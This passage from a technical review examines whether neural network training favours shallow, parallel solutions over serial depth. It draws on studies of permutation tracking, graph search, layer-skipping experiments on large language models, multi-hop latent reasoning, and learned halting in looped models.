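Deeper networks avoid this problem by combining two elements at a time. A recurrent network can do this in sequence, and a multilayer network can use a tree with about $\log_2 k$ layers. The table applies the formula to eight additions on a 12-hour clock.

| Network | Rounds of composition | Hidden units |
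|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1 | 6,912 |
| Multilayer, as a tree | 3 | 252 |
| Recurrent, as a chain | 7 | 36, used seven times |

The shallowest solution is 27 times the size of the tree, though far smaller than a lookup table, which would need about 430 million entries. With 20 additions, the shallowest solution would need about 66 million units. So even without a lookup table, a preference for the least depth can conflict with a preference for small circuits.

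The results about training cover only the network with one hidden layer. Marchetti and colleagues prove that this network learns the basic components of a group one at a time. These components are analogous to the frequencies that make up a sound. The order depends on how strongly each component appears in the numbers that encode the operations, and longer sequences increase the bias toward low-dimensional components. The proof assumes very small starting weights and training on all possible sequences at once. It also assumes that units that become active together keep representing the same component, as they did in experiments.

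For the two deeper designs, the paper only constructs weights that solve the task. An experiment with recurrent networks gives some evidence that training finds similar weights, but there is no proof. Marchetti and colleagues leave open when training favours algebraic shortcuts in transformers over serial composition or the tree. Their comparison could not test this, because each design can implement only one of the three solutions in the table. A recurrent network receives its inputs one at a time, so it cannot run the tree, and a network with $\log_2 k$ layers is too shallow for the chain.

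### Tracking permutations

Composing permutations comes closer to giving transformers a real choice between a serial and a parallel solution. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to read a sequence of permutations and output the composition so far after each one. They used the models' internal signals to work out which algorithm each had learned.

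In the chain, layer 1 computes the second composition, layer 2 the third, and so on. In the tree, each position first combines its own permutation with the previous one, then combines its result with the result two places back, then with the result four places back. The number of permutations each position covers therefore doubles at every layer. For a sequence of 16 permutations, the two algorithms would produce different numbers of correct answers after each layer.

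| Layer | Answers available in the chain | Answers available in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 15 | 16 | 16 |

A linear probe trained at each layer to read off the current answer can measure these numbers. A probe shows only that the information is present, so Li and colleagues also intervened on the models by changing the first permutation in the sequence, which changed the final answer. Then, at one layer, they replaced the signals at the first few positions with those from the original sequence and checked whether the original answer came back. The number of positions they had to restore shows how far the effect of the first permutation has travelled by that layer. This distance grows by one position per layer in the chain and roughly doubles with each layer in the tree.

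The models consistently learned one of two algorithms, across a range of model sizes, architectures and kinds of pretraining. One was the tree, and the other first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which takes a constant number of layers, and then used a tree for the rest of the answer. The choice varied a lot from run to run, and Li and colleagues could steer it by first training the model on an intermediate task. The second algorithm was often less robust on long sequences. Because both algorithms depend on a tree, we can learn little about depth from which one a model chose.

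They found no evidence of step-by-step composition (the chain), or of a fully parallel algorithm, "even when these are theoretically implementable". The chain is implementable when the network has roughly as many layers as there are permutations. This is the most direct evidence that training prefers the tree to the chain, but its strength depends on the training sequences. If some sequences have more permutations than the network has layers, the network needs the tree to compute the later answers. Because it uses the same weights at every position, it then computes the early answers with the tree too, even where the chain would have fitted. A clean test would train only on sequences short enough for the chain.

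The absence of the fully parallel algorithm is evidence against a simple preference for the fewest layers. For permutations of three objects, there is a solution whose depth does not grow with sequence length, so it is shallower than the tree on long enough sequences. At moderate lengths, though, its constant depth could exceed the tree's, which is only 7 rounds for 100 permutations.

Even a clear preference for the tree might have nothing to do with depth. The loss scores the answer at every position, so a partly built solution already lowers it. In the table, the chain's second and third layers each add one correct answer, while the tree's add two and four. If the network learns its solution roughly layer by layer, the tree therefore lowers the loss faster from the second layer onwards. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that transformers could fail to learn the composition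 of five-object permutations when training provided only a few of the intermediate answers, although recurrent networks still learned it.

In an ordinary transformer, the chain also requires more layers to learn the same rule, because each layer has its own weights. For 16 permutations, the chain needs 15 layers that have each learned to compose two permutations, while the tree needs only four. A recurrent network or a looped transformer reuses one set of weights, so it has to learn the rule only once. If ordinary transformers tend to learn the tree because fewer layers have to learn the rule, networks with shared weights might not have that tendency.

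### Training data and the choice of algorithm

The training data can decide the result even when the network and optimiser stay the same. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the task of deciding which points in a graph are connected by a path. The obvious serial method starts at one point and spreads outwards one link at a time, so a path of nine links takes nine rounds.

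A transformer can do this faster. If its signals record which pairs of points are within $r$ links of each other, an attention layer multiplies three copies of this record. This joins three short paths end to end and finds connections of up to $3r$ links. Starting from single links, the network can therefore find connections of up to 3 links after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. Ye and colleagues prove that $3^L$ is the exact limit for $L$ layers in a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, and the trained networks had the same limit. A standard two-layer network was also reliable up to nine links.

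A cruder method predicts that two points are connected if both have many links. It usually works on random graphs, but it fails on two separate clusters whose points all have many links. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 points. The model was nearly perfect on new random graphs but got almost no graph entirely right on pairs of separate ten-point chains. The longest path in these chains has nine links, which the model could have handled. Adding layers did not solve the problem.

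Removing the training graphs that contained connected points more than nine links apart solved this, and the same kind of network then generalised to the chains. In the simplified model, the weights split into a part that follows paths and a part that counts links, and both grow at first because both get easy pairs right. Disconnected graphs then push the link-counting weights down, because link counting predicts false connections in them. Connected pairs that are too far apart for the network to trace push those weights up, because the path-following part cannot help with them. The mix of graphs determines which effect is stronger, and the network can tolerate a small share of graphs with such distant pairs.

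The model relied more on link counting, the crude method, when the proper algorithm could not fit the data, and less when it could. The drop in the second case doesn't rule out a strong preference for the least computation, because link counting makes mistakes on the training graphs and so doesn't fit them as well as the proper algorithm. The experiment also doesn't compare a parallel solution with a serial one, because the proper algorithm is itself a fast parallel shortcut and a two-layer model is too shallow for a nine-round serial search.

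A one-layer network can follow chains of up to three links, but when Ye and colleagues trained one only on graphs with paths of up to two links, it failed on chains of three. It seems to have learned to follow chains only as long as the training data required, even though following three links would not have needed another layer.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies a task with two solutions that both fit every training example. A trigger word appears twice in a sequence, the second time at the end, and the network has to output the word that followed it the first time. An induction head does this by searching for the earlier trigger and copying the next word. But in the training sequences, there were always as many filler words before the first trigger as between the word to be copied and the second trigger. The right word was therefore always in the middle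 of the sequence, and a network could find it from the position of the last word alone.

The two solutions differ in how much the examples reinforce them. If the number of filler words is always 3, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the right word at position 5, so every example strengthens the same link from 9 to 5. If the number varies from 3 to 8, there are six such links, and each example strengthens only one. The rule of searching for the earlier trigger is the same in every case, so all the examples strengthen it. Kawata and colleagues express this as a ratio. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of $\ell$ filler words, then

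$$R = \frac{\max_\ell q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 when there is a single length and about 0.27 when the lengths 3 to 8 are equally likely. The paper proves that the network learns the general rule when $R$ is below a threshold, and that it fails on some rearranged sequences when $R$ is above a slightly higher threshold. Both thresholds are roughly inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger words, because the examples that teach the search rule are divided among the triggers. The proof is for training with a single large gradient step on each of the network's two weight matrices.

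Both solutions fit in one layer of this model, so the result concerns data rather than depth. The one-layer network can run an induction head only because the input at each position includes the previous word. In an ordinary transformer, an induction head typically takes two layers, one to find the previous word and another to search for the trigger, while the positional solution takes one. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer with AdamW, a common variant of SGD with weight decay, and again found that more varied data led to the general rule, though the change was less sudden. If this network did not also receive the previous word with its input, it had enough layers for both solutions and learned the longer one when the data were varied. Having fewer things to learn would then have mattered more than having fewer steps, since the positional solution is shorter but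 needs a separate link for every length.

### Learning a search one step at a time

Training can also produce a long serial procedure if the network outputs each step. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which looks for a target by following links to unvisited points and going back one step at each dead end. The transformer outputs each point it visits, so each forward pass only has to choose the next move.

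They prove that a two-layer transformer can learn this by gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, and that the trained network works on every directed graph with the same number of points. However, training changes only the weights that set the attention pattern in the second layer, and the rest of the network is fixed in advance. The training examples all come from one chosen graph with its points relabelled at random, and the starting weights have a special symmetric form. In the trained network, one attention head favours unvisited points and another favours the way back. The first signal grows faster, so the network turns back only when no unvisited point is available. In a test on 300 random graphs of 16 points, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 situations.

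The first layer lets each position see the word before it, and the second uses that information to choose a move. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single layer would need a representation whose size (attention heads times width times numerical precision) grows at least as $N^2$ for $N$ points, whereas two layers need only about $N \log N$. This is the same kind of trade-off between depth and width as in group composition, but the proof about learning covers only the two-layer network.

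More layers could make each choice better informed. For $k \geq 3$ layers, Ma and Sojoudi construct a network that checks whether the target is within

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps before it moves. That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten, because each additional layer doubles the distance the network can check from neighbouring points. They don't show that training finds this solution. Examples of ordinary depth-first search would give a deeper network little reason to learn it, since the next move in those examples doesn't depend on how close the target is.

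## How much of their depth do large language models use?

Li and colleagues compared a trained transformer with two algorithms they had written out in advance. Nobody can write out the algorithms that a large language model might use for ordinary text, so researchers disturb single layers of a trained model and measure what changes. These experiments show how the layers depend on one another, but not whether training favoured a shorter solution over a longer one.

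### What skipping a layer tests

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, first the output of attention and then the output of its small network (the MLP). In Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models, layer $\ell$ computes

$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = \hat h_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_\ell)).$$

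Norm rescales the stream to a standard size. This design is called pre-layer normalisation because the rescaling comes before each computation. A layer's contribution is everything it adds to the stream, $h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with some layer $s$ skipped, so that its input passed on unchanged. They then compared what each later layer contributed in the two runs. With bars for the second run, the relative change is

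$$C(s,\ell) = \frac{\lVert (h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell) - (\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means that layer $\ell$ adds exactly the same thing when layer $s$ is skipped, and a large value means that layer $\ell$ builds on what layer $s$ did. They also measured how much the skip changed the model's output probabilities, which shows whether a layer does necessary work. But every layer can be necessary even though many of them don't depend on one another, as in the tree with one composition per layer, so the effect on later layers is closer to a measure of serial depth.

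Another version of the test skips the layer only for tokens up to a chosen point and measures the effect on the tokens after it. A later token can use an earlier token's result only through attention in a higher layer, so this shows whether a layer produces partial results that the model goes on to use. The last layer can't have such an effect in any model, because no attention comes after it, but a middle layer could, because half the network is still above it.

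### The second half of the layers

Csordás and colleagues made most of their main measurements on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 10 random problems from GSM8K, a set of word problems in grade-school mathematics. They recorded the largest effect over all prompts and tokens, in case some layers are needed only rarely. The sample is small and covers one kind of problem, but most of the results agreed when they repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and on three Qwen 3 models.

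In the 70-billion-parameter model, layers in the first half made fairly steady contributions relative to the size of the stream. The contributions fell sharply around the middle, especially those of attention, and grew again only in the last few layers. Much of the first half tended to cancel parts of the stream, while the second half strengthened what was already there.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network affected later layers much less than skipping one in the first half. It also had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. But layers in the second half mattered about as much as early ones for the prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the stream at an intermediate layer. The resulting predictions started to approach the final ones around the middle of the network.

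They conclude that the second half of the layers mostly refines the probabilities for the next token, in steps that depend little on one another. The model therefore uses these layers, but largely in parallel. If thirty late layers each made a separate correction based on the same earlier results, deleting any of them would change the prediction, yet together they would lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps by only about one layer.

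Addition alone should cause some decline in layers' relative contributions. If every layer added a vector of the same size in an unrelated direction, the stream would grow with the square root of the number of layers. A layer's relative contribution would be 0.32 after 10 layers, 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 80. This gradual decline doesn't explain the sharp fall in the middle. Csordás and colleagues note that training could offset the stream's growth with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay discourages this.

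The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 was an exception to the common pattern of a weak second half. Its early layers worked mostly independently until about layer 40, where a single layer combined most of the information from earlier tokens. After that, all the earlier computation seemed to matter.

### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves problems step by step inside a forward pass, longer problems should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, a set of questions that each combine up to four facts, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect $e_\ell$ on later tokens:

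$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

With 20 examples at each level, this depth score did not rise with the number of facts (usually called hops) or with difficulty.

Csordás and colleagues also tested individual arithmetic problems by replacing the residual stream, at one token and one layer at a time, with an average that carried no specific information, and checking whether the answer changed. If the model kept a running total, later numbers would matter up to higher layers than earlier ones. Instead, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network. They take this to mean that the model does not compose partial results. The result is good evidence against a running total, but the model might still compose partial results in parallel, because adding numbers in a tree also uses all the inputs at the same time. A tree needs only one more round for four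 numbers than for two, a difference that would be hard to detect with these methods.

Researchers compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48, to see what deeper models do with their extra layers. For every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. The larger model therefore seems to spread a similar computation over more layers. If it had done the same computation in the same number of layers and then added something new, the best matches would have had the same layer number. The comparison covers only one pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

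Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used these methods to measure effective depth. They define it as the layer where contributions switch from cancelling the stream to strengthening it. Two alternative definitions use the logit lens. One is the layer where the divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the overlap between the five most likely tokens and the final prediction's top five first exceeds 0.3. The table gives their results on GSM8K for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models.

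| Parameters | Layers | Contributions change direction | Divergence halves | Overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

Effective depth grows with the number of layers by every measure, and by the first measure it stays at roughly 70 to 75% of the total. In plain image classifiers, by contrast, the classes separate at about the same layer however many layers the network has. If training preferred the fewest layers that suffice, effective depth should level off as models get deeper, but it keeps growing in these language models.

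Estimates of unused depth depend on the measure. In the largest model, the contributions change direction at layer 46 of 64, but the most likely tokens start to resemble the final ones only at layer 60. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially those based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence measure gives layer 20 on a test of everyday language, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on competition mathematics.

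Training on long chains of reasoning did not increase effective depth. Hu and colleagues compared the Qwen models with versions trained further on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. On competition problems, the layers' contributions changed direction at layer 30 in all three 14-billion-parameter versions. Harder tasks made little difference either. In the 32-billion-parameter instruction model, the change came at layer 43 on everyday language, 46 on grade-school mathematics and 43 on competition problems.

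These averages could hide deeper processing at a few tokens. Most tokens in a mathematical solution are routine, and a model that writes out its reasoning can spread a hard problem over many tokens without making any single token much harder to predict. A better test would require the model to give the whole answer in one token.

### Several steps in one forward pass

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, ran such a test with short family stories. In the simplest kind, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister called Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's ..." with "daughter". The stories had 2 to 10 links, and every answer was a single token.

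The right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for shorter stories than for longer ones in some of the larger models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original signal at a single token and layer to trace where the information went. Models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain of relationships was longer.

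These results show that models use somewhat more depth on harder problems, but they don't show that the models compose links one after another. For ten links, a chain would need nine compositions in a row, while a tree, which combines pairs in parallel, would need four rounds. Both need only one step for two links, so the depth used could rise with the number of links in either case.

Further training on the stories made the pattern clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older, smaller models. It was strongest when the training didn't preserve the models' general language abilities. Csordás and colleagues found only a marginal change when they trained a small Llama model further on arithmetic. But the models they trained on arithmetic from scratch used more depth for later steps, and used more of their layers if the loss counted only the answers and not the questions. They suggest that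 predicting unpredictable text takes up capacity that a model could otherwise use for computation. This evidence comes from four examples, so it is only a hint that the training objective affects depth.

Questions that combine two facts are harder to answer in parallel, because recalling the second fact usually requires the answer to the first. A model may guess instead. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model may answer "United States" just because her name and that country often appear together in its training text, so the researchers excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

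Such guesses may explain an odd result in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Layer-Order Inversion*. They inserted signals from inside a model into another prompt to see which names the model would produce from them. On four-hop questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question, and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6, at the token naming the subject. This reversal did not occur with two hops. The researchers propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. This method would be shallower than following the hops, but it is also less reliable, so the two are not equally good solutions.

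Testing models on invented facts avoids the problem of guessing. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts from their fine-tuning without writing out the intermediate step. They sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was already familiar. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes such failures to upper layers that have specialised in converting representations and don't carry out the second step. A looped design, which runs the same layers repeatedly, largely solved the problem. It seems that an ordinary transformer may have enough layers for both steps but not have learned the second step in the layers where it is needed.

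More capable models do better on familiar facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. He designed the questions so that the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
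| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so he counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's scores.

Accuracy falls sharply with each extra step. Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled numbers 89% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 36% when it also had to name the element with that sum as its atomic number. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%. Models were also better at adding several recalled numbers than at following the same number of hops, though the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

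The number of layers does not seem to be the only limit. The Opus 4 and Gemini scores in the table come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Without the filler, Gemini got only 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions right. The filler is the same for every question, so unlike a chain of thought, it can't carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. It lets the model do more computation in parallel, across more tokens, with the same number of layers. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 the relevant facts as tables and repeated the prompt, it answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers for at least some four-hop questions when it doesn't have to recall the facts from its weights.

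### Does more depth make models better?

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 openly available models and found that deeper ones performed better. Depth remained a highly significant predictor of performance after they controlled for model family and the widths of the stream and the MLP. The regression did not control for the amount of training data, so part of the effect may come from deeper models being trained on more data.

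Extra layers could also help without a longer chain of reasoning. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most layers do not assemble results step by step. When layers make gradual adjustments along a smooth path, more, smaller steps can follow that path more accurately. Deeper models would then predict better even if they had learned no new kind of computation.

The skipping test can't easily identify such a process. Suppose each of 90 layers rotates the stream by one degree. Skipping one layer changes each later contribution by only 1.7%, so the layers look nearly independent, even though together they rotate the stream by 90 degrees. A single matrix could do the whole rotation in one step. A low score could therefore come from either a network that works in parallel or one that spreads a simple operation over many small consecutive steps.

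### Normalisation and the residual stream

Late layers might be weak because of how the network is built. Pre-layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its size before each computation. When the stream is large, removing one earlier contribution barely changes what the next layer receives, and that layer's output barely changes the stream. Both effects lower the scores in a skipping test, whatever kind of solution SGD tends to favour.

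Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is the root cause of weak late layers. They trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalisation came. In the usual design, they could remove most layers after the first with negligible loss of performance. When normalisation came after the addition to the stream (post-layer normalisation), the late layers were important and the early ones expendable. BERT-Large, an older post-normalised model, showed the same pattern.

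This is strong evidence that the architecture affects which layers a model needs. But both designs had layers the model could do without, so moving the normalisation only changed where those layers were. The growth of the stream was also not entirely fixed before training, since its variance in the deeper layers rose substantially only after about 2,000 training steps. The variance reached about 175 in the last layer, where a contribution of size 1 changes the stream by about 8%.

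Sun and colleagues propose a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised signal in layer $\ell$ by $\sqrt{\ell}$. This limited the variance to about 25. In a model with a billion parameters, it also reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71, and removing late layers did more damage than it did without the scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) instead reports that disturbing later layers had smaller effects with this scaling, which suggests that the computation had moved to earlier layers. The lower perplexity is therefore not good evidence that the model used a longer chain of serial computation.

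A larger comparison points to the residual stream itself. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, trained on the same data with the same optimiser. The deeper models were narrower, so the extra layers did not add parameters. In the ordinary design, the loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. Most designs that only changed the normalisation also gained little or nothing from more depth.

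Two other designs improved steadily. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several and learn how to mix them. Their loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699. Full attention residuals give each layer its own weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, and their loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718. Wang and colleagues then tested layers in the last three quarters of a 32-layer model. They measured how often skipping one layer changed a later layer's contribution by more than 45%, and how often swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15%.

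| Design | Strong effects of skipping | Strong effects of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-connections | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full attention residuals | about 16% | about 46% |

Changing the connections therefore made late layers depend much more strongly on one another, even with the same optimiser and weight decay. The two post-normalised designs in the comparison did not show this increase, so pre-layer normalisation is probably not the whole explanation. Even with hyper-connections, removing any one later layer usually reduced accuracy on a set of science questions only modestly, so strong dependence between layers does not mean that each one is needed.

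Pre-normalised transformers, the ordinary design, can still benefit from many layers in other conditions. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), they improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. If the deeper models in those experiments also had more parameters, that could account for part of the gain.

The pattern also extends beyond models that predict the next word. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examines 26 protein models trained with several different objectives and finds that a subset of the layers often does much of the useful computation, while the rest make small refinements. Next-word prediction is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, though the arithmetic experiments by Csordás and colleagues suggest that the training objective still has some influence.

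### Unused depth and short solutions

No experiment on large language models has identified a longer and a shorter solution that fit the data equally well. The models' training loss never reaches zero, so a longer computation that predicted the text better would still lower it. If a model doesn't learn that computation, the gradient may have been too weak for training to find it, or the layers may have been unable to pass the intermediate results along. Neither explanation would mean that training favoured the shorter of two solutions the model could have learned.

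The same caution applies to multi-hop questions. A model can fit two separate facts without learning to combine them. If no training questions require the combination, learning the second step in the upper layers does not reduce the loss. When such a model later fails to combine the facts, it has failed to generalise, but its training did not involve a choice between a serial and a parallel solution.

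Some evidence suggests that the training procedure affects how much depth a model uses. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models that start with fewer layers and gain more during training generally have higher depth scores than models trained at full depth from the start. Wang and colleagues also found that the learning rate significantly affected the representations in the layers, so they used the same rate for most designs when comparing those representations. Neither result isolates a preference for short computation, but both make it unlikely that the architecture alone determines how a language model uses its layers.

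## Does training choose fewer steps when a model can vary their number?

An ordinary transformer runs every layer regardless of what it has learned, so researchers can only estimate how many layers it needs. Some other models repeat one computation and learn when to stop, so the number of serial steps results from training and researchers can count it directly.

Such models also allow a fairer comparison between the tree and the chain. They reuse their weights, so a longer computation doesn't require learning more of them, and weight decay doesn't penalise the extra steps. If SGD still favours short computations, the number of steps should stay low even when the loss doesn't penalise them either. But this number is only an upper limit on the useful steps, since a model could reach its answer at step three and keep running until step ten without changing it.

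### Learned halting

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network take several steps for each input, updating its state at each step. After each update, a halting unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these values add up to at least 0.99. With halting values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after three steps. Its output is the average of the three steps' outputs, weighted by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The last weight is 0.2 instead of 0.4 so that the weights add up to 1.

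Graves added a price on time to the loss. For one input, with $N$ steps and a weight of $R$ left for the last one, the loss becomes

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau\,(N + R).$$

In the example, $N + R$ is 3.2. The number $\tau$ sets the penalty for each step, and Graves found the networks quite sensitive to its value.

Graves also wrote that a network with no such limit would take as many steps as possible. This was a prediction, because the smallest penalty in the experiments was 0.0001. The gradient supports a weaker version of it. For a task with a single input, let $h_n$ be the halting value at a step before the last, $y_n$ the output at that step, $y_N$ the last output and $y$ the weighted average. Then

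$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,(y_n - y_N) - \tau.$$

The penalty always pushes $h_n$ up, which leads to earlier stopping. The other term pushes $h_n$ down when the last output is better than the one at step $n$, which leads to later stopping. If $\tau$ is zero and all the outputs are equally good, neither term pushes $h_n up or down. So without a penalty, the method has no preference for fewer steps, and it lengthens the computation only while later steps improve the answer.

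One of Graves's tasks was to tell whether the number of ones in a list of up to 64 values is odd or even. A small network that saw the whole list at once and took a single step got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra steps and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. At the weakest penalties, the number of steps varied widely from run to run. Graves concluded that training can find many correct solutions with very different running times. Some of these networks used far more steps once the list had more than about 32 values, and Graves took this as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. In another task, which chained up to ten logic gates, some networks took more than ten steps to work out a single gate.

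A strong preference for short computations should have prevented such waste. However, every network settled far below the usual limit of 100 steps. Graves had set the halting unit to start at about 0.73, so the networks stopped after two steps when training began. The low step counts could therefore reflect this starting point as well as the penalty.

Graves also tried a different penalty, which treated the halting values as probabilities and was based on the expected number of steps. Gradient descent reduced this penalty while the networks still ran for many steps. Suppose the first halting value is 0.98, just under the threshold, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. The network runs ten steps, but the expected number is only $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$. The tenth output has a weight of just 0.02, and the networks compensated by making the late outputs much larger than the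 early ones.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the time penalty with a target distribution. Their network has a probability $p_n$ of stopping at step $n$, and training minimises

$$\sum_n p_n L_n + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_G).$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss of the prediction at step $n$, and the KL term measures how far the stopping probabilities depart from a chosen distribution $p_G$. On the odd-or-even task, networks trained with a $p_G$ that averaged 10 steps took about 3. Three steps are too few to go through 64 values one at a time, so each step must have combined many of them. Banino and colleagues say that efficient use of computation arises "naturally as a form of Occam's razor".

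Among the halting experiments, this is the best sign of an unprompted preference for fewer steps. The pull towards 10 steps was weak, since with $\beta = 0.01$ always stopping at step 3 adds only about 0.025 to a network's loss, compared with 0.69 for guessing. But it was still a pull towards more steps than the networks took, so it doesn't explain why they took so few.

The starting point might explain it. An untrained halting unit of this kind typically outputs a value near one half, which gives an average of two steps. If these networks started there, training made their computations longer. The loss also tends to keep probability on the steps that have the most of it early in training. Because it multiplies each step's error by the probability of stopping there, a step with 60% of the probability gets six times as much training as one with 10%. A network could stay near step 3 for that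 reason without any general preference for fewer steps. Banino and colleagues report no run without the KL term. They included a penalty of zero when they tested Graves's method, but across those penalties they report only how well it solved the task.

### Looped transformers

The same feedback can favour more steps. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models called Ouro, which run their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers up to four times. After each loop, a gate gives a probability of stopping. Zhu and colleagues write that plain gradient descent moves nearly all of the stopping probability to the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so they gain probability, receive more training and improve further.

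To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewards spreading the probability over all the loops. *CHASE* (2026) uses a similar term to stop the gate from settling on a single depth in a looped state-space model, which reads text by updating a running state. The collapse Zhu and colleagues describe is the opposite of a preference for short computation. However, they present it as a reason for their design, and their comparison of target distributions never varies the strength of the corrective term.

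In that comparison, which used a model with 776 million parameters, targets that favoured early stopping gave a higher training loss than an equal spread, and the gap widened as they favoured it more strongly. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose with the number of loops, from 41% after one to 60% after two and 67% after three or four. Because the short and long computations did not fit equally well, a drift towards more loops would show only that training reduces the loss.

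Unstable training can also limit the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops and cut them to four after seeing sudden jumps in the loss. When a model ends up with a short computation for this reason, training has not selected it over a longer one that works.

The finished gates had an explicit price on computation as well. In a separate stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained the gate to continue only when another loop lowered the loss enough. If $I$ is the improvement, the target probability of continuing is

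$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A loop that brings no improvement gets a target of 0.44, and one that lowers the loss by 0.1 gets 0.99. The user then sets how much stopping probability must build up before the model stops. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, chose these thresholds on validation questions and found that the gates used between 2.5 and 3.9 loops on average, depending on the model and the benchmark. Those averages reflect the thresholds as well as the training.

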